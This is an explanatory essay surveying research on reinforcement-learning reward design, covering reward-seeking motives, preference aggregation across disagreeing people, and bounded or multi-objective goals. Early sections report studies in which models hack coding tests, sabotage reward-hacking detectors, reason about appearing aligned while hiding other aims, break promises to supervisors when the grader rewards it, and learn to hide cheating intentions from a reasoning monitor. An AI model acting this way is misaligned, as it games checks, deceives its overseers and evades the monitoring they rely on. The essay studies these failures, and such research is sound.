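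Language models raise a different problem for Turner's argument. They have already been trained on text about reinforcement learning and automated grading before reinforcement learning begins, so some of their early reasoning may already concern what a grader will reward. If that reasoning helps them score well, the mechanism Turner describes will strengthen it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which motives the reward function evaluates. Turner's argument therefore shows that reward-seeking is not inevitable, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

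### The same reward under two instructions

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) found that the same reward can produce very different motives, depending on how the training prompt frames the task. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew could be exploited. In one trick, the program quits early with a code that signals success, so the tests appear to pass.

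The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%.

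Both versions used the same environments and the same rule for awarding reward. A likely explanation is that the update strengthened whatever caused the model to cheat. Under the ordinary prompt, this included a willingness to do something the model had learned to regard as wrong, but when the model had permission, cheating was closer to following instructions. A vector of scores would have left the same ambiguity if successful cheating had raised every score.

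*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the technique, known as inoculation prompting, as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure reward-seeking directly. They define it as how much a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that serves its users acts the same as one that serves its grader whenever the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers had to create cases where users' wishes and the grader's rewards conflict.

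They could have described the grader's wishes in the prompt. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, while some stray text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. A late version of OpenAI's o3 model returned 4. But capable models may disbelieve such text, or recognise it as a test and choose whatever they think the evaluator wants to see. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training:

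1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used the first style.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

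grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the grader prefers its opposite

The other party was either the community of users or OpenAI's leadership, with an invented EU law as a control. The styles were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

The method needs the second party because, in early trials with only one party, models tended to assume that everyone shared that party's preference. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it. Likewise, a model that writes what its grader likes might be trying to please its users.

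To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified which party each copy had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

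The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
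|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A developer who saw the 9% result but not the 87% might conclude that the late model was more honest than the early one, but its honesty depended on what it thought would score well. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a test where the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

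Reward hacking does not prove reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might always skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering how anyone will grade it. But the two can occur together. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack, the grader gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The gap changed far less in a hacking version of Kimi K2.5, which fit Redwood's impression that this model had learned the habit less deeply.

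Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 has different internal representations for environments that are easy to exploit and those that are not, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So the model was using that representation to score well, at least some of the time.

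It is less clear how general the trend is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters, but the result suggests that training on automatically checked tasks doesn't always make a model a reward-seeker. The o3 results also come from models without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that some unnoticed feature of the documents may have favoured one party.

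### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking does grow in some training runs, the next problem is to explain why. *Physics of RL* offers a simple mathematical model that sorts a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that do not. Its starting point resembles an equation from evolutionary biology:

growth of a habit ∝ share × (1 − share) × (average reward with it − average reward without it)

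A habit's "share" is the fraction of attempts that show it. With the same difference in reward, a habit with a 50% share grows about 25 times as fast as one with a 1% share. So if the model quickly learns a trick that suits one environment, the difference in reward can disappear before a rarer habit, such as reasoning about the grader, becomes common.

Training an agent in more environments can change what it comes to want. Suppose a fixed training budget covers one environment in one run and 100 in another. In the second run, a trick that works in only one environment gets a hundredth of the practice, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could benefit from practice in all 100. Under the essay's assumptions, reward-seeking prevails if the environments are varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

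Those assumptions are strong. Reasoning about the grader must make the agent more skilled on average, and it must transfer between environments at least as well as direct skills do. The equations also assume that getting better at the task without such reasoning doesn't help the agent get better at it with such reasoning, which the essay itself calls unrealistic. Readers noted that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety in environments may favour general abilities of every kind, including those that developers want.

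Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) extends this approach with a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers verified the framework in experiments on several training set-ups. It predicts that, for the same computing budget, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

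This prediction complicates the lesson of the pebble collector. Training with white pebbles and grey litter would teach the agent that colour doesn't matter. It would not determine whether the agent becomes interested in round pebbles or in the counter on its casing, because the counter goes up correctly in every case. If the agent can reason about the counter, greater variety might make the counter the easier goal to learn.

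### The lesson of not getting caught

Steven Byrnes thinks the main problem is what rewards are based on. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on an agent's visible actions or the state of the world. Nearly all the rewards engineers use are of this kind, including scores from reward models that grade written responses.

Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying looks the same to the agent as a penalty for being caught lying. Suppose an agent earns 0 for admitting failure, 1 for cheating successfully and −1 for cheating and getting caught, and the check for cheating fails on 2% of tasks. An agent that cheats only on those tasks averages 0.02, while one that never cheats averages 0, so training slightly favours the agent that cheats. Byrnes expects this tendency to grow into scheming, where an AI pretends to be docile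 while it looks for a chance to escape control.

The example depends on the agent knowing which tasks lack a check, since an agent that cheats on every task averages −0.96. One reader therefore objected that overseers needn't be perfect, as long as the agent cannot systematically exploit their mistakes. Byrnes replied that the argument concerns what the AI would like to do if it were certain of success. He compared the AI to a child who enjoys climbing trees and sincerely wants to go to space, a wish that would be very hard to prevent even though the child won't get there.

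Byrnes doubts that developers could change what an agent wants by setting traps that look like unguarded opportunities and penalising the agent for taking them. A prisoner who is harshly punished for failed escapes learns which escapes fail, and would probably still leave if a riot opened the gates. Byrnes also rejects the hope that training will settle on "never cheat" because it is the simpler rule. Game-playing programs already learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost is blue, and "except when nobody is checking" is no more complicated.

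This is a good argument that behaviour-based rewards push in a bad direction, but it doesn't establish how far. A 2% advantage may be too small to overcome habits from earlier training. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future AI that learns much as the brain does, and thinks the argument would apply to language models if most of their competence came from reinforcement learning. The late version of o3 fits the prediction, since it mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader valued honesty and mostly broke it otherwise. But its conduct depended on what it believed about the grader rather than on its chance of escaping notice, which is a different test.

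### Rewards that read thoughts

Byrnes's alternative is a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking. An agent that planned to cheat would lose reward for the plan, even if nobody discovered the cheating. Byrnes believes human social instincts work roughly like this. A person may feel guilty just from imagining a theft that would certainly succeed. *Reward Function Design* (2025) treats these instincts as proof that some reward functions do not produce ruthless agents.

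Such a reward can still be a single number, because Byrnes wants to change the information that goes into it. By the same reasoning, ten rewards all based on outward behaviour would still teach an agent to avoid being caught.

A reward can depend on the agent's internal state and still be unsafe. A curiosity reward, for example, depends on that state, and Byrnes thinks curiosity makes alignment harder. The essay doesn't explain in detail how the pessimistic argument would fail for the right kind of reward. Byrnes discusses this further in a longer companion piece, but worries that its answer isn't quite right.

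A reader of the essay raised the more serious objection that an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, just as it could learn to hide its actions. Suppose a detector flags 95% of deceptive plans and the agent loses reward for each one flagged. The remaining 5% keep their full reward, so training favours forms of deception that the detector misses. The number of alarms would fall whether the agent had become more honest or only better at evading the detector. Byrnes partly agreed.

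In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. Light training of this kind helped, but with heavier training the model still cheated at a significant rate and stopped revealing its intention.

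The experiment doesn't prove Byrnes wrong, since it may be easier for a model to leave something out of its written reasoning than to disguise its internal activity. But it does give developers a reason to keep at least one detector out of the reward. Training then puts no direct pressure on the agent to evade that detector, so developers can still use it to find problems. They would have to avoid rerunning the training until the detector stopped flagging anything, however, because that would also select for evasion.

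### More scores to seek?

A vector of rewards does not necessarily weaken reward-seeking, because most training methods for language models still combine the rewards into a single number that determines each update. An agent that reasons about its grader can also reason about this combination. It could work out, for example, that a short answer now counts for more than a correct one.

A motive of this kind need not be about the reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a wider group of motives that are about equally plausible and carry different risks. A model might care about passing tests or pleasing whoever reads its work. If training uses several scores, it could attach such a motive to any of them.

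Separate scores could still make cheating less rewarding. If two graders make different mistakes, a trick that fools one may lose the agent points with the other, so honest work becomes the more reliable way to score well. This requires graders whose mistakes differ, and the reward models in an ensemble often make the same ones. Even with suitable graders, separate scores would only remove the reason to cheat during training. The agent could still learn to do good work because it scores well, then behave differently when it believed nobody was grading.

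Adding criteria might even encourage reward-seeking. If varied environments favour a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, a long and changing list of criteria could do the same. The habit would be especially useful to a model whose developers often changed how much each criterion counted without telling it. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody has reported testing it.

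No published experiment seems to compare reward-seeking in models trained on a vector of scores with reward-seeking in models trained on the sum of those scores. Researchers could train copies of a model on identical tasks and scores, one group with GRPO and another with GDPO, and measure the grader gap at several stages. A third group could be trained with one score left out of the reward. The first two groups might differ very little, since GRPO and GDPO both reduce the scores to one number before each update.

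## Can separate signals represent conflicting human values more faithfully?

A model that did exactly what its reward favoured would still serve people badly if the reward misrepresented what they wanted. Developers usually ask many people to compare pairs of answers, then train one reward model on all the choices. When those people disagree, the single score is a compromise between their preferences, and perhaps nobody decided how to weigh them.

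### What a reward model learns when people disagree

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b*:

chance of choosing *a* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of *a* − score of *b*)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

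This works well for one person who sometimes makes mistakes. But a reward model receives only the prompt and the answers, while people's choices also depend on who they are, which instructions they followed or even what day it was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They prove that, when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for rank. The proof assumes unlimited data, that every pair is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

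Suppose 100 people compare three answers:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |

With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. The pooled reward is therefore highest for B, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to both B and C.

This happens because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate match its actual one. A wins 60% of its comparisons against B and 60% against C, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, although 60% actually choose A.

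C is nobody's first choice, but A would win without it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding similar options can also change the winner, so the outcome can depend on which answers developers happen to include. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people have a reason to misreport their preferences. If 21 of A's supporters falsely ranked B last, B would fall to 119 points and A would win.

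Later work has found a worse failure and a possible exception. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues that when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, the fitted reward can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that the standard method does follow majority preferences if only one person judges each comparison. But a reward model generalises between similar comparisons that different people judged, so some of the averaging probably remains. Researchers are now looking for training objectives that satisfy chosen voting principles, as in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026).

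### Is the compromise a bad one?

B is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 people rank A last. Whether B is better overall depends on how strongly people feel, which rankings don't record.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem using an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their choices teaches the assistant to mention the grants less. Suppose the information takes 1 unit of benefit from each of 80 well-off students and gives 20 units to each of 20 poorer students. Mentioning the grants adds 320 units of benefit overall but loses 80% of the comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone.

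*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies a more favourable case, in which people choose less consistently when two options are close. Their choices then carry some information about how strongly they feel, but this information is limited. Suppose people pick an option worth 1 to them over an option worth 0 about 99% of the time, and each person makes only one comparison. Then for any training method, there is some population where it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average benefit.

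The standard method can fall far short of this limit, especially when training also has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as developers normally require. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, has the best possible worst-case result. In the example above, it would always answer A. It does this without giving different groups different rewards, so developers can fix part of the problem just by changing how they pool people's choices.

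They can also change whose choices they pool. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares models trained on ratings from a representative panel with one trained on ratings from everyone who contributed to PRISM, a large collection of people's ratings of chatbots. On a Bradley–Terry scale, the model trained on the strictest panel's ratings scored 0.384 and the model trained on everyone's scored −0.070, so the panel's model would win about 61% of direct comparisons between the two.

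### A score for each attribute

Disagreement can also come from mixing criteria. For half the comparisons in a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, people judged which answer was more helpful and honest, and for the other half, which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

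| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious reading of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The reward model in the last row gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when the answer does well on one criterion and badly on the other. The researchers judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that are helpful but harmful. When they used the middle of the range instead, the same reward model scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time. This method works even if nobody recorded which criterion each person used.

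If developers do have that information, they can train a separate score for each attribute. People or a stronger language model rate answers for qualities such as correctness, coherence and wordiness, and the reward model learns to predict each rating. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, compared this approach with a single score, and with a joint model that learns both kinds of score from a shared internal representation. They used RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Guessing would get about 50%. These are the results for reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small Google model:

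| Reward model | Larger training sets | Smaller training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| Attribute scores | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| Joint model, using its single score | 72.8% | 71.0% |
| Joint model, using its attribute scores | 63.6% | 65.4% |

The attribute scores did much worse alone, but the single-score and attribute models learned from different data. The single-score model had 400,000 or 40,000 pairwise choices, while the attribute model had about 240,000 answers rated by an AI or 20,000 rated by people. Zhang and colleagues explain that good attribute ratings are hard to collect in large numbers. The joint model learned from both kinds of data, so its advantage may come partly from having more data.

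Attribute scores can work well in larger models. A joint model with 8 billion parameters reached 90.4%, the same as another model of the same size that had nearly 30 times as many attribute ratings. However, the joint model used a second network to weight the attributes, and that network learned the weights from pooled pairwise choices. If people disagree about how much politeness matters, such a network averages over their disagreement, much as a single score does.

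Umer and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training single-score and three-dimensional reward models of the same size on the same data. Their own method did much better with the three-dimensional model. They also tried two methods that first reduce that model's output to one score per answer. In all four comparisons using these methods, the three-dimensional model led to a lower length-adjusted win rate than the single-score model, for example 39.45% against 42.55%. The extra dimensions therefore helped only when the training method used them.

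GPT-4 Turbo judged those chatbots, so the results don't show which reward model better predicts human judgements. Duan and colleagues' reward model, which uses many internal factors, did predict held-out human preferences better than an ordinary one. But it learned those factors from the data, so they may not match any attribute that people would name. The evidence so far suggests that more internal structure can improve accuracy, but it doesn't suggest that scoring named attributes is enough to do so.

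Current benchmarks also reveal little about conflicting values. *RewardBench 2* (2025) averages a reward model's accuracy over six domains. One domain allows several valid answers, but in the other five the model has to pick the only correct answer from four. It could get a perfect score on those five without representing any disagreement between people.

### A reward for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argued that a single reward cannot serve groups with different preferences. Its alternative trains a reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The paper tested this method on GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter model.

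Suppose each group's reward in the three-answer example equals its Borda points, and ignore the penalty. Always answering A gives the larger group 2 and the smaller group 0. Always answering B gives the larger group 1 and the smaller group 2. The best policy under the max-min rule is to answer B two-thirds of the time and A one-third, which gives each group an average reward of about 1.33.

This calculation assumes that a point means the same to both groups. Their choices cannot establish this, so someone has to decide how to compare the groups. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores would fit its choices equally well. It would also make that group look better off, and the max-min rule would protect the other group instead.

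Another problem is that a small group's reward model has little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested this with GPT-2 and simulated groups who judged film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared mostly about a positive tone but also liked short reviews. The paper compared separate reward models with one in which part of the network learns common tastes from everyone's choices and each group has its own mixture of those tastes. The table shows how well the trained model satisfied the minority. For comparison, a model trained on the groups' true preferences scored 0.808.

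| Minority's share of the data | Separate reward models | Shared tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 |

Complete separation worked worst for the smallest minority, the kind of group it is supposed to protect. The results were less clear on school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, Socratic ones. Sharing helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but separate reward models did better at 15% and 20%. These comparisons don't include a pooled reward, so they don't show how much either method improves on one. *MPO* (2025) adds that max-min training can be unstable and requires a lot of computation because it needs several reward models.

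### A blend for each user

Users often don't all need the same answer. If A, B and C are styles of writing, a chatbot could give A to the 60 people who prefer it and B to the other 40. Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, does this with less computation than training a model for every user. Developers fine-tune a copy of one base model on each reward, then average the copies' parameters. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) describes the simplest version, which weights each copy in the average by how much the user values its reward. A user who cares equally about helpfulness and safety gets an equal blend of the two copies. According to the paper, the blend may do poorly on every objective if the copies differ greatly.

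Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) measured how much this simple version loses in *Evolutionary Soups*. They blended copies of Llama 2 7B in many proportions and found the best blend for each prompt. A risky question, for instance, needs more weight on safety than a harmless one. The best blends scored up to 13.1% higher than the simple version when balancing helpfulness and safety, and up to 24.7% higher on summaries. These figures are upper limits because the researchers chose each blend after seeing its score. Even with all the weight on helpfulness, the best blend beat the helpfulness copy by 6.4%, so part of the gap may be luck.

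Kong and colleagues' method trains small networks that choose a blend for each prompt and for each layer of the model. An evolutionary algorithm produces a varied set of these networks, and the user's weights determine which one to use. On average, the method satisfied users' weights better than the other adjustable methods on all three tasks. On a task that combined harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, training a new model for each set of weights worked better. Kong and colleagues ran most of the rival methods only once, and the reward models that guided training also supplied the main scores.

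Letting users choose the weights is riskier when an answer affects other people. Kong and colleagues asked their system how to hack a computer network. It refused and suggested legitimate security resources when helpfulness and safety had equal weight, but gave practical advice on the attack when all the weight was on helpfulness. They warn that anyone with access to the trained parts could easily obtain a less safe version. A provider could require a minimum weight for safety, but it would then be deciding part of the trade-off for everyone.

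### Who chooses the attributes, weights and groups?

Developers who score attributes separately have to choose them, and a value that nobody lists gets no score. They can instead have the reward model learn the dimensions, as Umer and colleagues do, but people may not recognise the learned dimensions as values. Attributes can also overlap. If ratings for correctness, coherence and helpfulness all rise with general quality, the separate scores add little information about what people disagree on.

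Someone also has to set the weights. Agnihotri applies constrained learning to language models, replacing the weights with thresholds. Thresholds may be easier to discuss, but someone must still choose them. One reply is that a pooled reward also has weights, but they are hidden, because a group that makes more of the comparisons has more influence. Harsanyi's theorem implies that anyone who accepts the usual conditions on rational choice will find it hard to avoid using some set of weights. Separate scores at least let people see the weights and argue about them.

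Like Hayes and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues argue that engineers should not settle the trade-offs alone. They add that an agent with separate signals could recognise an unfamiliar conflict and ask for help. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If there is time, the system can consult a person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision for review. This is still a proposal, and it works only if the system already has a signal for animal safety.

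Dividing people into groups can also give harmful preferences more influence. Suppose 95 people want polite answers and 5 want abusive ones, and each group gets a reward of 1 for what it wants and 0 otherwise. The max-min rule would make the model abusive half the time, while a pooled reward would keep it polite. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

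Developers could rule out abusive answers before applying the max-min rule, but they could not tell from the choices alone which preferences to exclude. If 5% of students wanted information about Pell Grants and everyone else preferred to skip it, the comparisons would show the same 95-to-5 split as the vote on abuse.

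## Do bounded goals keep an agent from maximising one thing?

After choosing an agent's goals, developers still have to decide how much of each it should pursue. The pebble collector that Silver and colleagues imagined always gains from one more pebble. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that AI systems should instead have several goals with set points, as animals do for food, water and temperature.

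### Set points, satisficing and diminishing returns

Pihlakas suggests penalising each goal by the square of its distance from its set point:

reward = −(w₁ × gap₁² + w₂ × gap₂² + …)

Pihlakas's reward formula is close to Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula. The highest possible reward is 0, which the agent gets when every goal is at its set point. An agent told to make 100 paperclips loses as much for making 110 as for making 90. Once it has made 100 and met its other goals, Pihlakas expects it to sit idle. It would also have less reason to resist shutdown.

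Having several goals matters because an agent whose only goal was to get 100 paperclips could do any amount of damage to get them. If it also has set points for electricity use and noise, moving either one away from its set point counts against it. Squaring the gaps penalises large deviations disproportionately, so being 10 units off on one goal gives a penalty of 100, while being 1 unit off on each of ten goals gives a total penalty of 10.

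The formula still produces a single number. The protection against maximising one thing comes from the shape of the goals and from what the designer measures, and both are possible with a scalar reward.

Satisficing and diminishing returns also limit how hard an agent pursues a goal, but they treat excess differently. The table shows how four quantities of paperclips score under simple versions of each rule.

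| Paperclips | Set point of 100 | Satisficing at 100 | Diminishing returns (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2,500 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | −810,000 | 1 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | about −1 trillion | 1 | 13.8 |

A satisficing agent accepts any result that is good enough, so if 100 paperclips are enough, it has no reason to prefer 100 to a million. A million is a bad result only if the agent has a set point, such as exactly 100 paperclips, and counts overshooting it as an error.

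Satisficing can also cover several goals at once, as in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). But an agent can meet a target on average and still miss it badly on individual days. The coin flip between the orchard and the river, for example, meets a target of (5, 5) on average, but the squared gaps from that target add up to 50 every day, compared with 2 at the marsh.

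With diminishing returns, another paperclip is always worth something, so an agent with no other goal would keep making them. Diminishing returns produce balance only when goals compete for the same effort. Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns for things like money, where having more is not harmful in itself, and set points for needs like food.

Squared penalties can also make an agent fixate on one goal. Suppose one goal is stuck 50 units from its set point and another is 10 units away. Closing the first gap by one unit reduces the penalty by 99, compared with 19 for the second, so the agent keeps working on the first even if it can make little progress. Pihlakas acknowledges this and says the agent must sometimes abandon a goal. Something similar may have happened when Dulberg and colleagues fixed one internal level far above its set point and their single-network agent lost control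 of the other three.

### Adding a penalty for side effects

Another approach leaves the main goal unbounded and adds a separate penalty for disturbing the environment. A delivery robot shouldn't knock over furniture no matter what it is delivering, so the same penalty can work for many tasks and cover harms the designer forgot to list.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) tested agents of this kind in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. They calculated impact using a potential, which is a score for each observed state of the environment. The agent's impact reward is the change in that score from one step to the next. Ignoring discounting, if moving a vase lowers the score by 1 and putting it back raises it by 1, the two rewards cancel.

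The agents chose actions by variants of a lexicographic order. In one variant, the agent first tried to keep its impact within a threshold, then maximised its task reward. The baseline was an ordinary Q-learning agent with a single objective. In each test environment, the researchers trained the agents on one reward and graded them with a separate score for what the designer wanted.

Agents using these threshold rules could find policies that balanced the task against its side effects. However, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, note that the agents sometimes stopped doing anything useful during learning, when the risk of crossing the threshold seemed too high. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues also found that noise in the value estimates caused problems, because when one objective has strict priority, even tiny errors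 can determine which action the agent takes.

Smith and colleagues replaced the threshold with a smooth curve. Their most successful rule, called SFELLA, converts the value x of each objective as follows and adds up the results:

- if x is above 0, the score is ln(x + 1)
- otherwise, the score is 1 − e^(−x)

Under SFELLA, gains count for less as they grow, and losses count for rapidly more. This is called a soft maximin because it mostly protects the worst-served objective without ignoring the others. Suppose one plan earns 10 on the task and −3 on impact, and another earns 1 and 0. With a plain sum, the first plan wins by 7 to 1. Under SFELLA, the first scores about −16.7 and the second about 0.7. A task reward of roughly 194 million would be needed to make up for an impact of −3, but a task reward of 1 is enough to make up for −0.5.

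In small grid worlds, SFELLA learned faster than the threshold rule on three of four tasks and performed equally well after training. It was also relatively robust to changes in an objective's scale. The researchers then compared it with an older rule, MORE, which scores each objective as −e^(−x). Under MORE, going from 5 to 10 adds only 0.007 to the score, compared with 0.61 under SFELLA. The two did similarly well on a simple foraging task. When the researchers added a resource that didn't run out, the SFELLA agent collected more of it and gave up very little of the old one.

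This is good evidence that a smooth curve can work better than a threshold, at least in small environments. It isn't evidence for set points, because SFELLA never penalises having too much. Smith and colleagues also describe a rule that squares deviations from a safety target but leaves the task reward linear. Under that rule, a deviation of 10 subtracts 100 from the total, so any plan that adds more than 100 to the task reward still raises the total. If the task reward has no limit, it could eventually outweigh the penalty for almost any damage.

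Measuring impact is difficult too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a poor measure can give an agent a reason to prevent every irreversible change, including changes that others make, such as a person eating the last apple. They trace these incentives to the designer's choice of a baseline state and of a way to measure deviation from it. Their own version builds on a baseline in which the agent does nothing, so that the agent is not penalised for what would have happened anyway. A later review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), described the early results as promising for some kinds of side effect but identified important unsolved problems.

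### Can agents learn to stop at enough?

A reward with a set point is useful only if training produces an agent that stays near it. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tests this in a set of small grid worlds. In the simplest, food is unlimited and more is always better. In others, the agent can observe its internal levels of food, or of food and drink, and loses points when a level is too low or too high.

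Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, for about a million steps in each of 100 trials, then tested them on unfamiliar layouts. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. The table gives average scores, using the best of three network designs for each algorithm.

| Task | Random actions | DQN | PPO | A2C | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
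| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 0.62 | 19.90 |
| Food with a set point | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.29 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink with set points | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −184.54 | 16.12 |

DQN was almost perfect at collecting unlimited food, but with set points it did about as well as acting at random. When the layout stayed the same in training and testing, its best score with one set point rose only to −72.91. The hand-written rules show that the tasks are solvable.

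Pihlakas doesn't isolate the cause of the failure, and it isn't inevitable. In another grid world, Dulberg and colleagues' agents earned reward for each reduction in drive and learned to hold four levels near their set points. The difference might come from the form of the reward, the algorithms or the environments. Writing a set point into the reward was not always enough to make an agent keep to it.

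### Language models with two set points

Pihlakas also ran the language model GPT-4o mini on the grid worlds, without changing its parameters. It scored 19.95 with unlimited food and −92.75 with one set point, though each score comes from only one trial.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the grid, so that a model only had to type how much to consume or harvest. They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, in ten trials of 100 steps for each task. After every step, the model received the current levels and its rewards as text.

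With one set point, both models mostly kept the level near its target despite random disturbances. With two independent set points, both tended to push one level far too high, often after dozens of successful steps. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both levels for about 40 steps, then kept consuming the second resource regardless of its level. The second level finished 227 units above its target of 100.

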